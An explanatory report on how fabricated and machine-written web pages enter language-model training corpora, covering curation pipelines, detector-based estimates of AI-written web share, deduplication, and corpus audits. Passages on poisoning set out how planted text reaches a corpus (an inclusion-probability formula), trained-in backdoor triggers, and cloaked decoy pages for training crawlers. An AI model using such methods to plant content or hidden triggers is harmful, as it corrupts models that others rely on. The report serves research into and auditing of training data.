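# How fabricated web content and fake personas shape what language models learn

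## How web pages become training text, and the ways they can be fabricated

Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection called the corpus. Most of that text comes from the public web, which contains encyclopedias, court records and careful journalism, but also plagiarised articles, advertising disguised as news and opinion columns credited to people who do not exist. Earlier language models wrote a growing share of the web's text. What a model learns depends on which of these pages are included in its corpus.

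Machine-written pages and fabricated pages are easy to confuse, but many pages are only one of the two. A machine-written page is one whose main text a language model generated or substantially rewrote. A fabricated page is one that misrepresents its facts, its author or its origin, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### From web page to model

An article's path from a small news site to a training corpus usually begins with Common Crawl, a public archive whose software, called a crawler, visits web pages and saves copies. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the month's crawl contains 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. Only 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive, so it may well contain many copies of the same article.

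Developers then turn the raw captures into training text, a process known as curation. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing Common Crawl data, describes the core design of existing pipelines as largely homogeneous. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for each stage of curation, where a document is the text from one capture of one page.

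| Stage | Web documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Captures from 104 crawls, to the end of 2024 | 252.6 |
| After rule and language filters | 38.8 |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 |

First, a text extraction program strips out the menus and page code and keeps the main text. Rule filters then discard pages from blocked addresses, pages that are too short or too long, and pages full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases. A language filter keeps the documents that a small classifier recognises as English. This removes French articles from the Olmo corpus, but another corpus may include them. *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers other languages, starts from the roughly 60 percent of Common Crawl documents that fall below a similar English threshold.

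Deduplication first removes documents that are exact or near copies of others, then long passages that recur across documents. The Olmo developers kept the version with the latest crawl date from each group of near-copies. This is a sensible way to get a page's current text, but the choice doesn't depend on who wrote it. If the crawler reached a plagiarist's near-copy after its last visit to the original, deduplication could keep the plagiarist's version.

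A quality classifier, which is a small model, then scores documents by their resemblance to examples chosen as good. For Olmo 3, those examples included plain-language explanations from an online forum and several collections of chatbot conversations. Nobody checks facts or bylines at this stage. The developers sorted the documents into 24 topics and 20 quality bands, then drew their training mix from the bands, repeating some of the higher-scoring text. About one capture in eighty contributed to the mix. That ratio understates our article's chance of inclusion, because the starting figure counts every repeat visit to the same page.

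Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, adjusts the model's internal numbers so that each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in the corpus becomes a little more probable. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, for example by training it on sample conversations. Developers can also train an existing model further on new documents with the same next-token objective, which is called continual pretraining. It lets researchers study how a set of documents affects a model with less computation than training one from scratch.

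### Training and retrieval

A chatbot can also use retrieval, which means fetching a web page when someone asks a question. The page's text goes into the model's input and influences the answer, but it doesn't change the model.

OpenAI's crawler GPTBot collects pages that may be used for training, while OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search results. A third bot, ChatGPT-User, visits a page when a user's request calls for it. A site owner can use robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors, to allow the search crawler and block the training crawler. If a site allows both, however, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so the owner cannot tell from the visitor log how the text was used. Robots.txt rules may also not apply to visits that users trigger.

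The same false article can therefore reach a chatbot's answer through training data or through a search tool. Someone who sees the chatbot repeat the falsehood does not yet know which route it took, and the difference matters for tracing it. The Common Crawl text in Olmo 3 stops at the end of 2024, so it cannot include an article published the following spring, but a search tool attached to the same model could have found that article the day it went up. Deleting the article eventually stops search tools from finding it, but a model that has already trained on it keeps whatever it learned.

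### Kinds of fabricated page

The simplest kind is the scraped copy, which is text that someone has taken from another site and republished, usually by automated means. In its search spam policies, Google gives the example of a site that republishes other people's content without adding anything or even citing the source. Such a page misrepresents only its origin, so every sentence on it may be accurate. A newspaper running the same agency story under licence may publish identical wording.

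A spun page is a copy that software has reworded to look original, for instance by swapping in synonyms. The rewording can garble the meaning, such as by turning "heart failure" into "heart disappointment". A machine-translated page contains text that software has translated from another language, which is harmless if disclosed but misleading if the text is presented as original local writing. One article on a supposed Israeli think tank's website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". That government was usually called the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several related languages. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) treats the phrase as a probable relic of machine translation from a Slavic original.

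The term "machine-written" describes how a page's text was produced, whether or not the text is true. If a roofing firm has a chatbot draft an accurate, openly labelled description of its services, the page is machine-written but not fabricated. People can also write false pages without a chatbot. Definitions of machine-written text vary in scope. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) counts text that a language model revised as well as text that it generated, so its figures can include articles that a person wrote and a chatbot edited.

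Persona-faked pages appear under an invented author or a real person's stolen name. An Iran-based operation invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in more than a dozen outlets. One of the seven, Ervin B. Hoskins, had a column on the war with Iran in a weekly newspaper in Florida. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* named the operation Bogus Bylines. The operators had ChatGPT revise their drafts to suit each outlet. Mina (2026) points out in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that the deception did not make the arguments false, so readers were wrong about who was speaking but not necessarily about anything else.

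Money is as common a motive for fabricating web content as politics. Tangermann (2026), in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, reported that after Brown Brothers acquired the site Space Daily, the company published articles there under the name of a NASA engineer it had made up. Wired and Business Insider withdrew features by a freelancer, "Margaux Blanchard", over concerns that they were likely AI-generated fiction, according to Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*. A stolen name is harder to catch than an invented one because the person exists and has published real work. Ben Touati left the trade site Esports Insider in March 2026, and months later 28 casino articles appeared there under Touati's byline. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI articles appear under former Esports Insider writer’s byline*, describes the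 articles as AI-generated and reports that Touati denies writing them.

Coordinated propaganda consists of many pages and accounts that push the same political line while hiding who runs them. The think tank with the odd German coalition is an example. It called itself the International Burke Institute, claimed famous scholars as its experts and published a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia. Social media accounts, some apparently posing as ordinary users, spread its articles. People very likely working from Russia used ChatGPT to generate many of the promotional posts.

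The institute's site also shows how much these kinds overlap. When OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts, it found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Some were credited to the wrong people. A study of migration policy, for example, appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. One article could therefore be a scraped copy, a persona-faked page and part of a propaganda campaign at once, even if its text was sound scholarship. None of the site's articles came from OpenAI's own models. Searching only for machine-written text could miss most of this site, and checking only for false statements might miss the copied scholarship.

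Unlike all of these, decoy pages are never seen by human visitors. The site's software recognises a crawler and sends it different content. Google calls this cloaking when the aim is to manipulate search rankings and mislead users, and gives the example of a page that shows travel destinations to search engines and discount drugs to people. A spammer could send a decoy to a training crawler in the same way, as could a site owner who wants to feed filler to unwelcome bots. Anyone auditing a corpus should look at the archived capture, because the live page in a browser may have entirely different content.

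### Sites, pages, documents and tokens

A statement such as "a tenth of the web is machine-written" is ambiguous unless it specifies the unit, such as sites or pages, because sites differ enormously in size. Visokay and colleagues sorted the domains in Common Crawl by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a domain. In August 2026 the top group, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, made up 0.001 percent of domains but 2.7 percent of pages. The two lowest groups, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, held 99 percent of domains and 70.5 percent of pages. If every page in the top group were machine-written and no other page were, machine-written text would appear on one domain in 100,000 but make up one page in 37.

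The number of documents can also differ from the number of pages. An article that Common Crawl captured in ten separate crawls is one page, but it supplies ten documents before deduplication and perhaps one afterwards. Studies also set their own minimum length. Visokay and colleagues leave out any page with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which excludes pages such as login screens and changes the denominator.

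Counting tokens comes closer to measuring what a model trains on than counting documents does, and the two counts can give different shares because documents vary in length. In the final mix for *Olmo 3*, academic PDFs are about 2 percent of documents and 13.6 percent of tokens, while computer code is nearly 14 percent of documents and 6.9 percent of tokens. If machine-written pages are shorter than average, their share of tokens will be smaller than their share of pages. Curation also changes their share, since it drops some documents and repeats others. The percentage of web pages that are machine-written is therefore only a starting point for estimating the percentage in a training corpus.

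### What an assessor has to find out

Someone judging a corpus needs to establish how much fabricated or machine-written content it contains, measured in a unit that suits the purpose. They also need to establish what that content changes in the model, whether someone could plant it on purpose, and whether the developers can remove it.

A model's belief here means its measurable preference for one factual statement over a competing one, with no claim about inner experience. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measures opinions about rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, in a similar way. The test takes a sentence that favours one company, swaps the names, and checks which version the model rates as more probable. The result is averaged over 20 such pairs that were absent from training, and runs from 0 percent (always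 the rival) to 100 percent (always the chosen company). A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. False pages could harm calibration without overturning a belief, for example by leaving the model still right about a fact but much less sure of it.

Poisoning means deliberately placing content where it will enter training data, to change a model's behaviour. The purpose may be to make the model produce particular claims or to make it perform worse. One possible result is a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, so ordinary testing may never reveal it. Because poisoning is defined by intent, the term doesn't cover the Hoskins columns, which were sent to newspaper editors for human readers, though a model trained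 on them would still learn from them.

Whether planting works depends on the inclusion probability, the chance that text placed on a web page ends up in the final corpus. For text that an outsider adds to someone else's page, Graf and colleagues write it as a product:

P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(crawler and extraction capture it, given that) × P(curation keeps it, given both)

If content is likely to be dropped at any one stage, it is unlikely to affect what a model learns. An advertisement that is visible on the page but missing from the extracted text has practically no chance of doing so, however many pages carry it.

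Removal is easiest before training, because afterwards it may require retraining the model from scratch, as Graf and colleagues note. But filters can use only the document itself. The Hoskins column was in fluent English, and the Florida newspaper was real. Its publisher had received the column through an organisation that had supplied the paper for years, and found it thoughtful. The evidence against the byline came from OpenAI's records of how the operators had used ChatGPT and from social media account data that pointed to Iran, neither of which a filter could get from the column's text.

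## Estimating how much of the web is machine-written

Estimates published in 2026 of the machine-written share of the web range from a tenth of pages to half of new articles. Most of the researchers sampled the same archive, Common Crawl, and ran similar detectors. Their figures differ mainly because they counted different things at different dates and only Visokay and colleagues corrected for their detectors' mistakes.

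Detectors respond to how a text reads, so these figures count machine-written pages, whether or not they are fabricated.

### From a population to a percentage

The first step is to choose the population, the set of pages that the percentage will describe. Visokay and colleagues used Common Crawl captures with at least 500 characters, about 58 percent of the total. This population leaves out pages behind logins and most social network posts, so the result describes longer writing on the open web.

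Visokay and colleagues sampled up to 20,000 domains, spread over six PageRank tiers, from each of 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They used tiers because a simple random sample would include few pages from the most heavily linked sites, which hold a small share of all pages. They took every domain in the top tier, roughly 900 per crawl. They then picked pages at random within each sampled domain, for a total of 5.1 million pages.

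The researchers then extract each page's main text, because detectors expect continuous prose and leftover menus or legal notices can cause false positives. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of whole websites, traced some of its errors to disclaimers that the extraction program had failed to remove from a shopping site.

Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors on the extracted text. Open Pangram is a small language model that the detection company Pangram trained on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated writing. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, and needs no labelled examples. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing, but some human writing is highly predictable too. The system by He and Govindan, which uses Binoculars, wrongly flagged a site that hosts the Bible, a text that appears often in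 language models' training data.

After correcting for such errors, the researchers weight the results to match the makeup of the whole web. Suppose half of a sample comes from central sites, where 12 percent of pages are machine-written, and half from peripheral sites, where 28 percent are. The sample average is 20 percent. But if central sites hold only a tenth of the web's pages, the weighted figure is 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 28 = 26.4 percent. Visokay and colleagues did this with much finer groups, defined by language, text length, PageRank tier and domain ending.

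### Correcting for detector error

A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written pages that it flags. Its specificity is the share of human-written pages that it correctly leaves alone, so a specificity of 99 percent means a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The pages it flags are a mixture of correct and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

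Rearranging this gives the standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99 percent flags 10 percent of pages, the true share of machine-written pages is 0.09 / 0.79, or 11.4 percent. Out of 1,000 pages, about 114 would be machine-written. The detector would catch 91 of them and wrongly flag 9 of the 886 human-written pages, for 100 flags in all.

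The result depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 95 percent instead, the same 10 percent flag rate would imply a true share of 6.7 percent. At 90 percent specificity, the estimate would be zero, because false alarms alone could account for every flag.

Even a good correction adjusts only the total and doesn't identify which flags are wrong. He and Govindan give the example of a web where 5 percent of sites are mostly machine-written and a detector catches all of them, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Among 1,000 sites, it correctly flags 50 and wrongly flags 9 or 10 of the other 950, so about one flag in six is wrong.

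An earlier study by the same group, *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025), had this problem. It flagged 4.3 percent of 10,479 sites from Common Crawl as machine-written, but it also flagged 1.2 percent of the sites whose captures all predated ChatGPT. If that error rate held for the whole sample, more than a quarter of the flagged sites were false alarms.

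Old pages are the best available test of how often a detector wrongly flags human writing, because people wrote nearly everything on the web before 2022. Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on 30 crawls from 2019 to 2021 and counted every flagged page as an error. They had set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1 percent of the human text in a benchmark, a standard set of test documents. On the crawled pages, it flagged 4.5 percent of those in English alone and 28.5 percent of those that mixed English with another language. Many of these errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused them. Anyone who assumed the benchmark's 1 percent error rate applied to web pages would therefore overestimate how much of the web is machine-written.

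Some of those flagged pages could in principle have been early machine-written text. To check, Visokay and colleagues ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged only two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires text known to be machine-written that also resembles text on the web. Open Pangram caught about 90 percent of fully generated English text in the benchmarks, but only 72.5 percent after excluding a collection it had trained on. Using the higher number would have made the final estimate about a fifth too low. For other languages, sensitivity was only 36 percent, measured on text from 2023-era models. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample were in languages the validation data did not cover.

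### Estimates for the whole crawl

Visokay and colleagues combined the old pages, the benchmarks and the new pages in one statistical model. They estimate that 23.6 percent of eligible pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95 percent credible interval of 22.9 to 24.4. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share varies widely by type of page.

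| Kind of page, August 2026 | Estimated share with AI-generated or AI-edited text (%) |
|---|---|
| On the most central domains | 11.6 |
| On the least central domains | 27.5 |
| English only | 32.8 |
| English and another language | 20.2 |
| No English | 17.0 |
| .com | 29.5 |
| .org | 14.6 |
| .edu | 6.1 |
| .gov | 5.8 |
| 300 words or more | 30.2 |
| Under 150 words | 15.2 |

The two least central tiers account for 79 percent of the growth since December 2021. Central sites still had lower shares when Visokay and colleagues gave every tier the same mix of languages, lengths and domain endings. The range barely changed, running from 11.1 percent in the most central tier to 26.7 percent in the least central.

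The overall estimate is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. A detector may flag more pages than it did in 2021 because the web contains more machine-written text or because the detector now mislabels more human text, and the data cannot fully separate these explanations. The main model assumes that error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Variants that keep this assumption give estimates between 22.3 and 24.2 percent. Without any shift, the estimate is 27.7 percent, but that version fits the data much worse. When Visokay and colleagues let specificity change gradually in a small pilot, the estimate for the end of the period fell to between 9 and 22 percent, and neither version fit the data clearly better.

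The second detector, Binoculars, did little to resolve this. It was supposed to independently check English pages, but it flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged. The estimate therefore rests mostly on Open Pangram, even for English. "About a quarter" is a reasonable summary, but the estimate is not reliable to a decimal place.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center got a much lower figure with the same detector. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, they took 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl crawls, from January 2021 to July 2026, and flagged 10 percent of the pages in the last sample. In the 2026 samples, they flagged about 9 percent of .com pages, 4.6 percent of .org pages and 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages, a pattern similar to the one Visokay and colleagues found.

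Detector error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, which implies a specificity near 99 percent. If its sensitivity was 80 percent, the true share is the 11.4 percent calculated above. Even a sensitivity of 50 percent would raise the share to only 18 percent, still far below the 32.8 percent that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages.

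The choice of pages matters more. Pew's sample includes English pages of any length, and the detector read all the body text instead of an extracted article. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their own set-up would flag roughly 13 to 19 percent on this basis, which closes much of the gap but leaves at least three percentage points. Pew's threshold may account for the rest. Its lower false-alarm rate on old pages, 1 percent compared with 4.5 percent, suggests a stricter setting, which would probably also miss more machine-written text.

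The methodology published with Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* compares the study's detector with a commercial Pangram detector on 62,370 pages. The two agreed on 96 percent of pages, but high agreement is easy to reach when both classify most pages as human. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.61. That is good enough to track a trend but not to judge a single page.

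### Estimates for websites and new pages

He and Govindan counted whole sites whose informational prose is mostly machine-written, excluding those where a person wrote the text and a language model polished it. For each site, they ran Binoculars on 15 pages and gave the spread of scores to a simple classifier. Binoculars often misjudges individual pages, but an error on one page matters less when 14 others count too. They trained and tested the classifier on 10,000 sites from 2014 and 1,172 copies in which a language model had replaced the main text. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.12 percent of the human-written sites and missed 1.5 percent of the machine-written ones.

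They then applied it to 117,069 English-language sites that Common Crawl had captured between 2020 and July 2026, and flagged 7.3 percent. The study's headline figure, 20.9 percent, covers only the 2,839 sites that first appeared in their data in 2026. The figure for sites from the first half of 2025 was 25.0 percent. He and Govindan suspect the figure fell because text from newer language models is harder for Binoculars to detect.

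Their tests support that suspicion. In September 2026 they created 67 sites with the AI website builder Wix, and their system flagged none of them. It also missed every site they generated with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. He and Govindan therefore present their figures as lower bounds. Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a small test, but running it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

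The same method flagged 13.6 percent of the sites it could classify among Bing's results for 10,000 how-to queries in 2025. Bing ranked the flagged sites almost as highly as the others, so a chatbot that uses a search engine could easily retrieve them too.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated how much newly archived web text is machine-written. They drew 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025, with a target of 10,000 addresses a month. Each address was a page the archive had just captured for the first time, with at most one per host. They call these new websites, but a new page on an old site would also count. They kept English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words and ran the commercial detector Pangram v3 on the longest paragraph. By mid-2025, it classified about 35 percent as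 AI-generated or AI-assisted. They chose Pangram because it made no errors on texts of more than 50 words in their tests, but those tests used only 20 human and 20 machine-written samples for each length, too few to rule out an error rate of a few percent.

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the growth of machine-written text had made the web less accurate. A language model extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 people looked for evidence for or against them. The researchers then compared each month's share of refuted claims with its level of AI text. The correlation was −0.19, meaning that months with more AI text tended to have a slightly smaller share of refuted claims, but a correlation of that size would arise by chance about 27 percent of the time.

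This is weak evidence that machine-written pages are as accurate as others. The test compares months with one another rather than machine-written pages with human-written ones. Each checker handled claims from five articles, so the study covered at most about 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month. With 33 months, only a correlation stronger than about 0.34 would have counted as statistically significant. The study could easily have missed a moderate difference in accuracy.

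Dolezal and colleagues found that pages classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33 percent more alike than human-written pages on a measure of similarity in meaning, and about twice as positive in tone. The similarity could be a concern for someone building a corpus even if every page is accurate, because the same number of documents would cover a narrower range of ideas.

The highest estimate comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a May 2026 study by the marketing firm Graphite. Graphite selected 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl with publication dates between January 2020 and March 2026. It averaged the results of three commercial detectors and classified 49.9 percent of articles from the first quarter of 2026 as primarily AI-generated. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that "primarily AI-generated" means most of an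 article's text looked AI-written or AI-assisted, and that many articles now mix human and AI writing.

Graphite found that each detector's error rates were below 2 percent on average. It measured false alarms on real articles published before ChatGPT, and misses on articles it had generated with a standard prompt. It did not test generated drafts that a person had revised, which are probably harder to detect.

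### Why the figures can all be right

| Study | What the percentage counts | Date | Correction for detector error | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | None | 10 |
| He and Govindan | English sites that are mostly machine-written, among those first seen in 2026 | January to July 2026 | None | 20.9 |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | False alarms and misses | 23.6 |
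| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, one per host | Mid-2025 | None | 35 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | None | 35 |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | None | 49.9 |

Estimates differ most between the whole web and recently added pages. Pew Research Center's two figures come from the same sample, in which 10 percent of all pages and 35 percent of pages published since ChatGPT show signs of AI. The figures are consistent if about 1 percent of older pages are wrongly flagged and newer pages make up roughly a quarter of the sample. That calculation assumes that dated pages are typical, but only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date in their code, and Pew notes that these are not a random subset of the web.

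The two 35 percent figures also cover different periods. Dolezal and colleagues' figure is for pages that entered an archive around mid-2025, while Pew's combines pages published over more than three and a half years. If the share has been rising, Pew's figure for the most recent pages alone would be higher than 35 percent.

The figures of 20.9 and 23.6 percent are close only by coincidence, because one is a share of sites and the other is a share of pages. He and Govindan would probably not count a site with three machine-written pages out of 15, but Visokay and colleagues would count those three pages.

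The disagreement about growth is harder to explain. Graphite found that the machine-written share of new articles had levelled off near 50 percent since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the share across the whole web was growing faster. A steady flow of new articles that are half machine-written would keep raising the overall share, but the rise should slow as that share approaches 50 percent. The rise could speed up if other kinds of page, such as business listings and product descriptions, are catching up with articles, or if owners are rewriting old pages. He and Govindan found some evidence of change within existing sites. Of 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's launch, 14 percent had clearly more machine-like text afterwards, compared with about 1 percent when the researchers shuffled the dates.

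These studies are less independent of one another than their number suggests, because all except He and Govindan's used a Pangram detector, alone or with others. If Pangram's detectors miss a type of text, it could be missing from all the Pangram-based figures.

### From the crawled web to a filtered corpus

The age of the crawls alone makes a large difference to the machine-written share of a training corpus. Olmo 3's web text stops at the end of 2024. Calculated back from Visokay and colleagues' growth rates, the machine-written share of eligible pages was about 11 percent in January 2025, less than half the August 2026 figure. Most of the 104 crawls behind the corpus predate ChatGPT, which lowers the share further, although keeping the latest page from each group of near-copies favours newer text.

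Filtering could raise or lower the machine-written share. Keeping only English pages and dropping short ones would raise it, since English pages and long pages both have above-average shares. Long pages also supply more tokens, so the machine-written share of tokens may exceed the share of pages. But the difference by length is uncertain, because Visokay and colleagues had to assume that their detectors were equally sensitive to short and long texts. Drawing more heavily on university and government sites would lower the share. A quality classifier that gives high scores to clear explanations might also give them to chatbot prose, particularly if its examples of good text include chatbot conversations, as Olmo 3's do.

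He and Govindan's study comes closest to measuring how much filtered text is machine-written. Before running Binoculars, they discarded pages that failed the rule filter for Dolma, an open training corpus. That filter rejects pages with heavy repetition, few common English words or too many bullet points. It removed about 15 percent of the English pages long enough to analyse. Among the sites with enough surviving pages, 20.9 percent of the newest sites were still mostly machine-written, so such filters let a lot of generated prose through. But they did not compare the share before and after filtering, apply a quality classifier or draw a final training mix.

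An assessor with access to a training corpus can measure directly how much of it is machine-written by applying the same procedure to the final training mix. The assessor would sample documents in proportion to their tokens and run a detector on the text exactly as the model would see it. Documents captured before 2022 can supply the false-positive rate, as they did for Visokay and colleagues. Finding a particular content farm in the corpus would show that some generated text got through, but not how much. Using the detector to remove documents is riskier than using it to count them, because the correction formula can adjust the total for detector errors but can't restore human-written pages removed by mistake.

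## Counting copied and spun pages and invented authors

Detectors of machine-written text can't identify copied pages or invented authors. Finding copies requires comparing documents with one another, which software does well for verbatim text but badly for reworded text. To identify invented authors, researchers would need evidence from outside the text, which nobody appears to have gathered for a whole corpus.

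### How software finds copies

A program finds exact copies by computing a short fingerprint, or hash, from each document's text and looking for repeats. Identical texts always have the same hash, but changing a single character, such as a digit in a date, changes the hash. Counts of removed copies, such as those for *Olmo 3*, do not measure plagiarism, because they include repeat captures of the same page and articles republished under licence.

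*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a paper on multilingual corpora, describes a typical way to find near-copies. The program breaks each document into overlapping runs of five characters, known as shingles. It then compares two documents by their Jaccard similarity:

similarity = number of shingles in both documents / number of shingles in either document

Comparing every pair in a large corpus would take far too long. A shortcut called MinHash summarises each document as a signature, in this case 112 numbers. Two documents agree on any one of these numbers with a probability equal to their similarity. The program divides the signature into 14 bands of eight numbers and compares only pairs that agree on a whole band. The chance that a pair with similarity *s* gets that far is

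1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

This is 92 percent at a similarity of 0.8 but only 5 percent at 0.5. The program treats two documents as near-copies if their estimated similarity exceeds 0.8. It keeps one document from each linked group.

Pages that borrow only part of their text usually survive this step. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, MinHash removed just 0.225 percent of the text. A separate test of 2,944 remaining documents found 180, about 6 percent, with at least half their content in the corpus's training portion. In large corpora, near-copies can also survive. The Olmo developers split their documents into 32 groups and ran MinHash within each one, so it could miss matches between groups.

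Rewording defeats the method because each changed word alters every shingle that contains it. Some pipelines use runs of five words instead of five characters. The sentence "The council voted on Tuesday to close the old bridge" has six five-word runs. Replacing "close" with "shut" changes four of them, so the two versions share only two of ten distinct runs, a similarity of 0.2, although they mean the same thing. One synonym would barely lower the similarity of a long article, but spinning software changes words throughout.

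Published descriptions of MinHash disagree about whether it catches paraphrased text. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) says it catches lightly paraphrased or reordered text, while *DecomposeRL* (2026), which used it on short factual claims, reports that it misses paraphrased pairs. Both are plausible, because changing one word affects a larger share of a short claim than of a web page.

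A translation shares almost no shingles with its original. Pipelines such as *FineWeb2* also deduplicate each language separately, so they never compare the two.

Another method compares meaning, which takes more computation. A small language model converts each document into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), a paper on a model for the manufacturing industry, combined this method with MinHash and removed about 80 percent of its web documents. The 80 percent is not a count of spun pages, because the source corpus had been deduplicated only within each crawl and still held many ordinary repeats. Two firms' independent descriptions of the same machine may also match. Anyone using this method to count spun pages would need people to read a sample of the matched pairs, and would also have to work out which text came first, because similarity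 alone does not show that.

### Spun and translated pages before chatbots

Article spinners, which reworded text using a thesaurus, existed before chatbots. Scientific American compares AI rewriting to them because both can turn one text into endless variations that add nothing new. There appears to be no published estimate of the share of spun pages in a modern training corpus. Deduplication figures cannot provide one because deduplication tends to miss spun pages.

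Researchers know more about translated pages. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) examined 6.38 billion web sentences that software had matched with a translation. Of these, 57.1 percent had versions in three or more languages. The sample left out sentences without a translation, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the web is translated. English sentences with versions in at least eight languages averaged 60 characters, compared with 104 for those in only two, and sentences in many languages were also more predictable. This suggests that publishers were mass-translating short, simple content.

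Earlier auditors mostly read samples by hand. *Quality at a Glance* (2021) checked multilingual corpora, mainly in the languages with the least data, because almost nobody had evaluated their quality sentence by sentence. Another team documented the English corpus C4 in depth the same year. Both audits came before ChatGPT, so neither covers pages added by later crawls.

### Two recent corpus audits

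Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, looked for a cheaper way to repeat such audits. They gave a language model search tools and asked it to find systematic defects in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, which has 26.5 million documents from 96 Common Crawl crawls. The model could read up to 300 documents per run, and each of the three runs cost less than $3. For each defect, it wrote a rule that selected the affected documents, so the researchers could count them across the whole corpus. A native speaker then labelled a sample from each group without knowing how the documents had been chosen.

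| Group of documents | Number | Share of corpus (%) | Judged defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance content farm | 1,408,437 | 5.32 | 14 of 19 |
| Adult keyword spam | 102,474 | 0.39 | 16 of 19 |
| Machine-translated health articles | 73,835 | 0.28 | 1 of 14 |
| Czech or mixed Czech and Slovak | 44,251 | 0.17 | 17 of 21 |
| Random comparison sample | | | 2 of 25 |

All three runs detected the content farm, which spanned 2,851 subdomains of a free hosting service. Many of the subdomains were named after phrases such as the Slovak for "how to get rich". The farm's pages were long, so they made up 12.3 percent of the corpus's words.

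The count of 1.4 million is exact, but it covers everything on that hosting service, including any legitimate pages. The speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled pages defective, or 74 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 51 to 88 percent. If that range holds for the whole group, defective farm pages make up between 2.7 and 4.7 percent of the corpus. "Defective" here means unusable or not in Slovak, so the label does not show who or what wrote a page.

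The farm's pages passed deduplication because MinHash found practically no near-copies of them (their average group size was 1.00). According to the model's description, the pages were scraped fragments stitched together, sometimes switching language partway through. A page built from many sources may share too little with any one of them to count as a copy. Detectors of machine-written text might also miss such pages if humans originally wrote the fragments.

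Language filters did no better, because the farm's average score for being Slovak was 0.98, far above the cutoff of 0.667. When Šuppa and colleagues tried stricter limits on language and duplication, 86.6 percent of the farm's documents passed, compared with 52.0 percent of the rest of the corpus. These limits would therefore have increased the farm's share from 5.3 to about 8.6 percent.

The farm's share of Slovak documents varied widely by crawl date. The farm was almost absent before 2022, reached 38.7 percent in a crawl from early 2023, and had fallen to 0.39 percent by the last crawl in 2024. A developer who used only a few crawls from the peak would therefore get a much higher share of farm documents than the 5.3 percent average.

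Finding the farm did not require an AI agent. A random sample of 300 documents would contain about 16 of the farm's pages, and the same model spotted the farm when Šuppa and colleagues showed it such a sample. The agent's advantage was that it measured the group exactly and produced a rule that others could run on later crawls.

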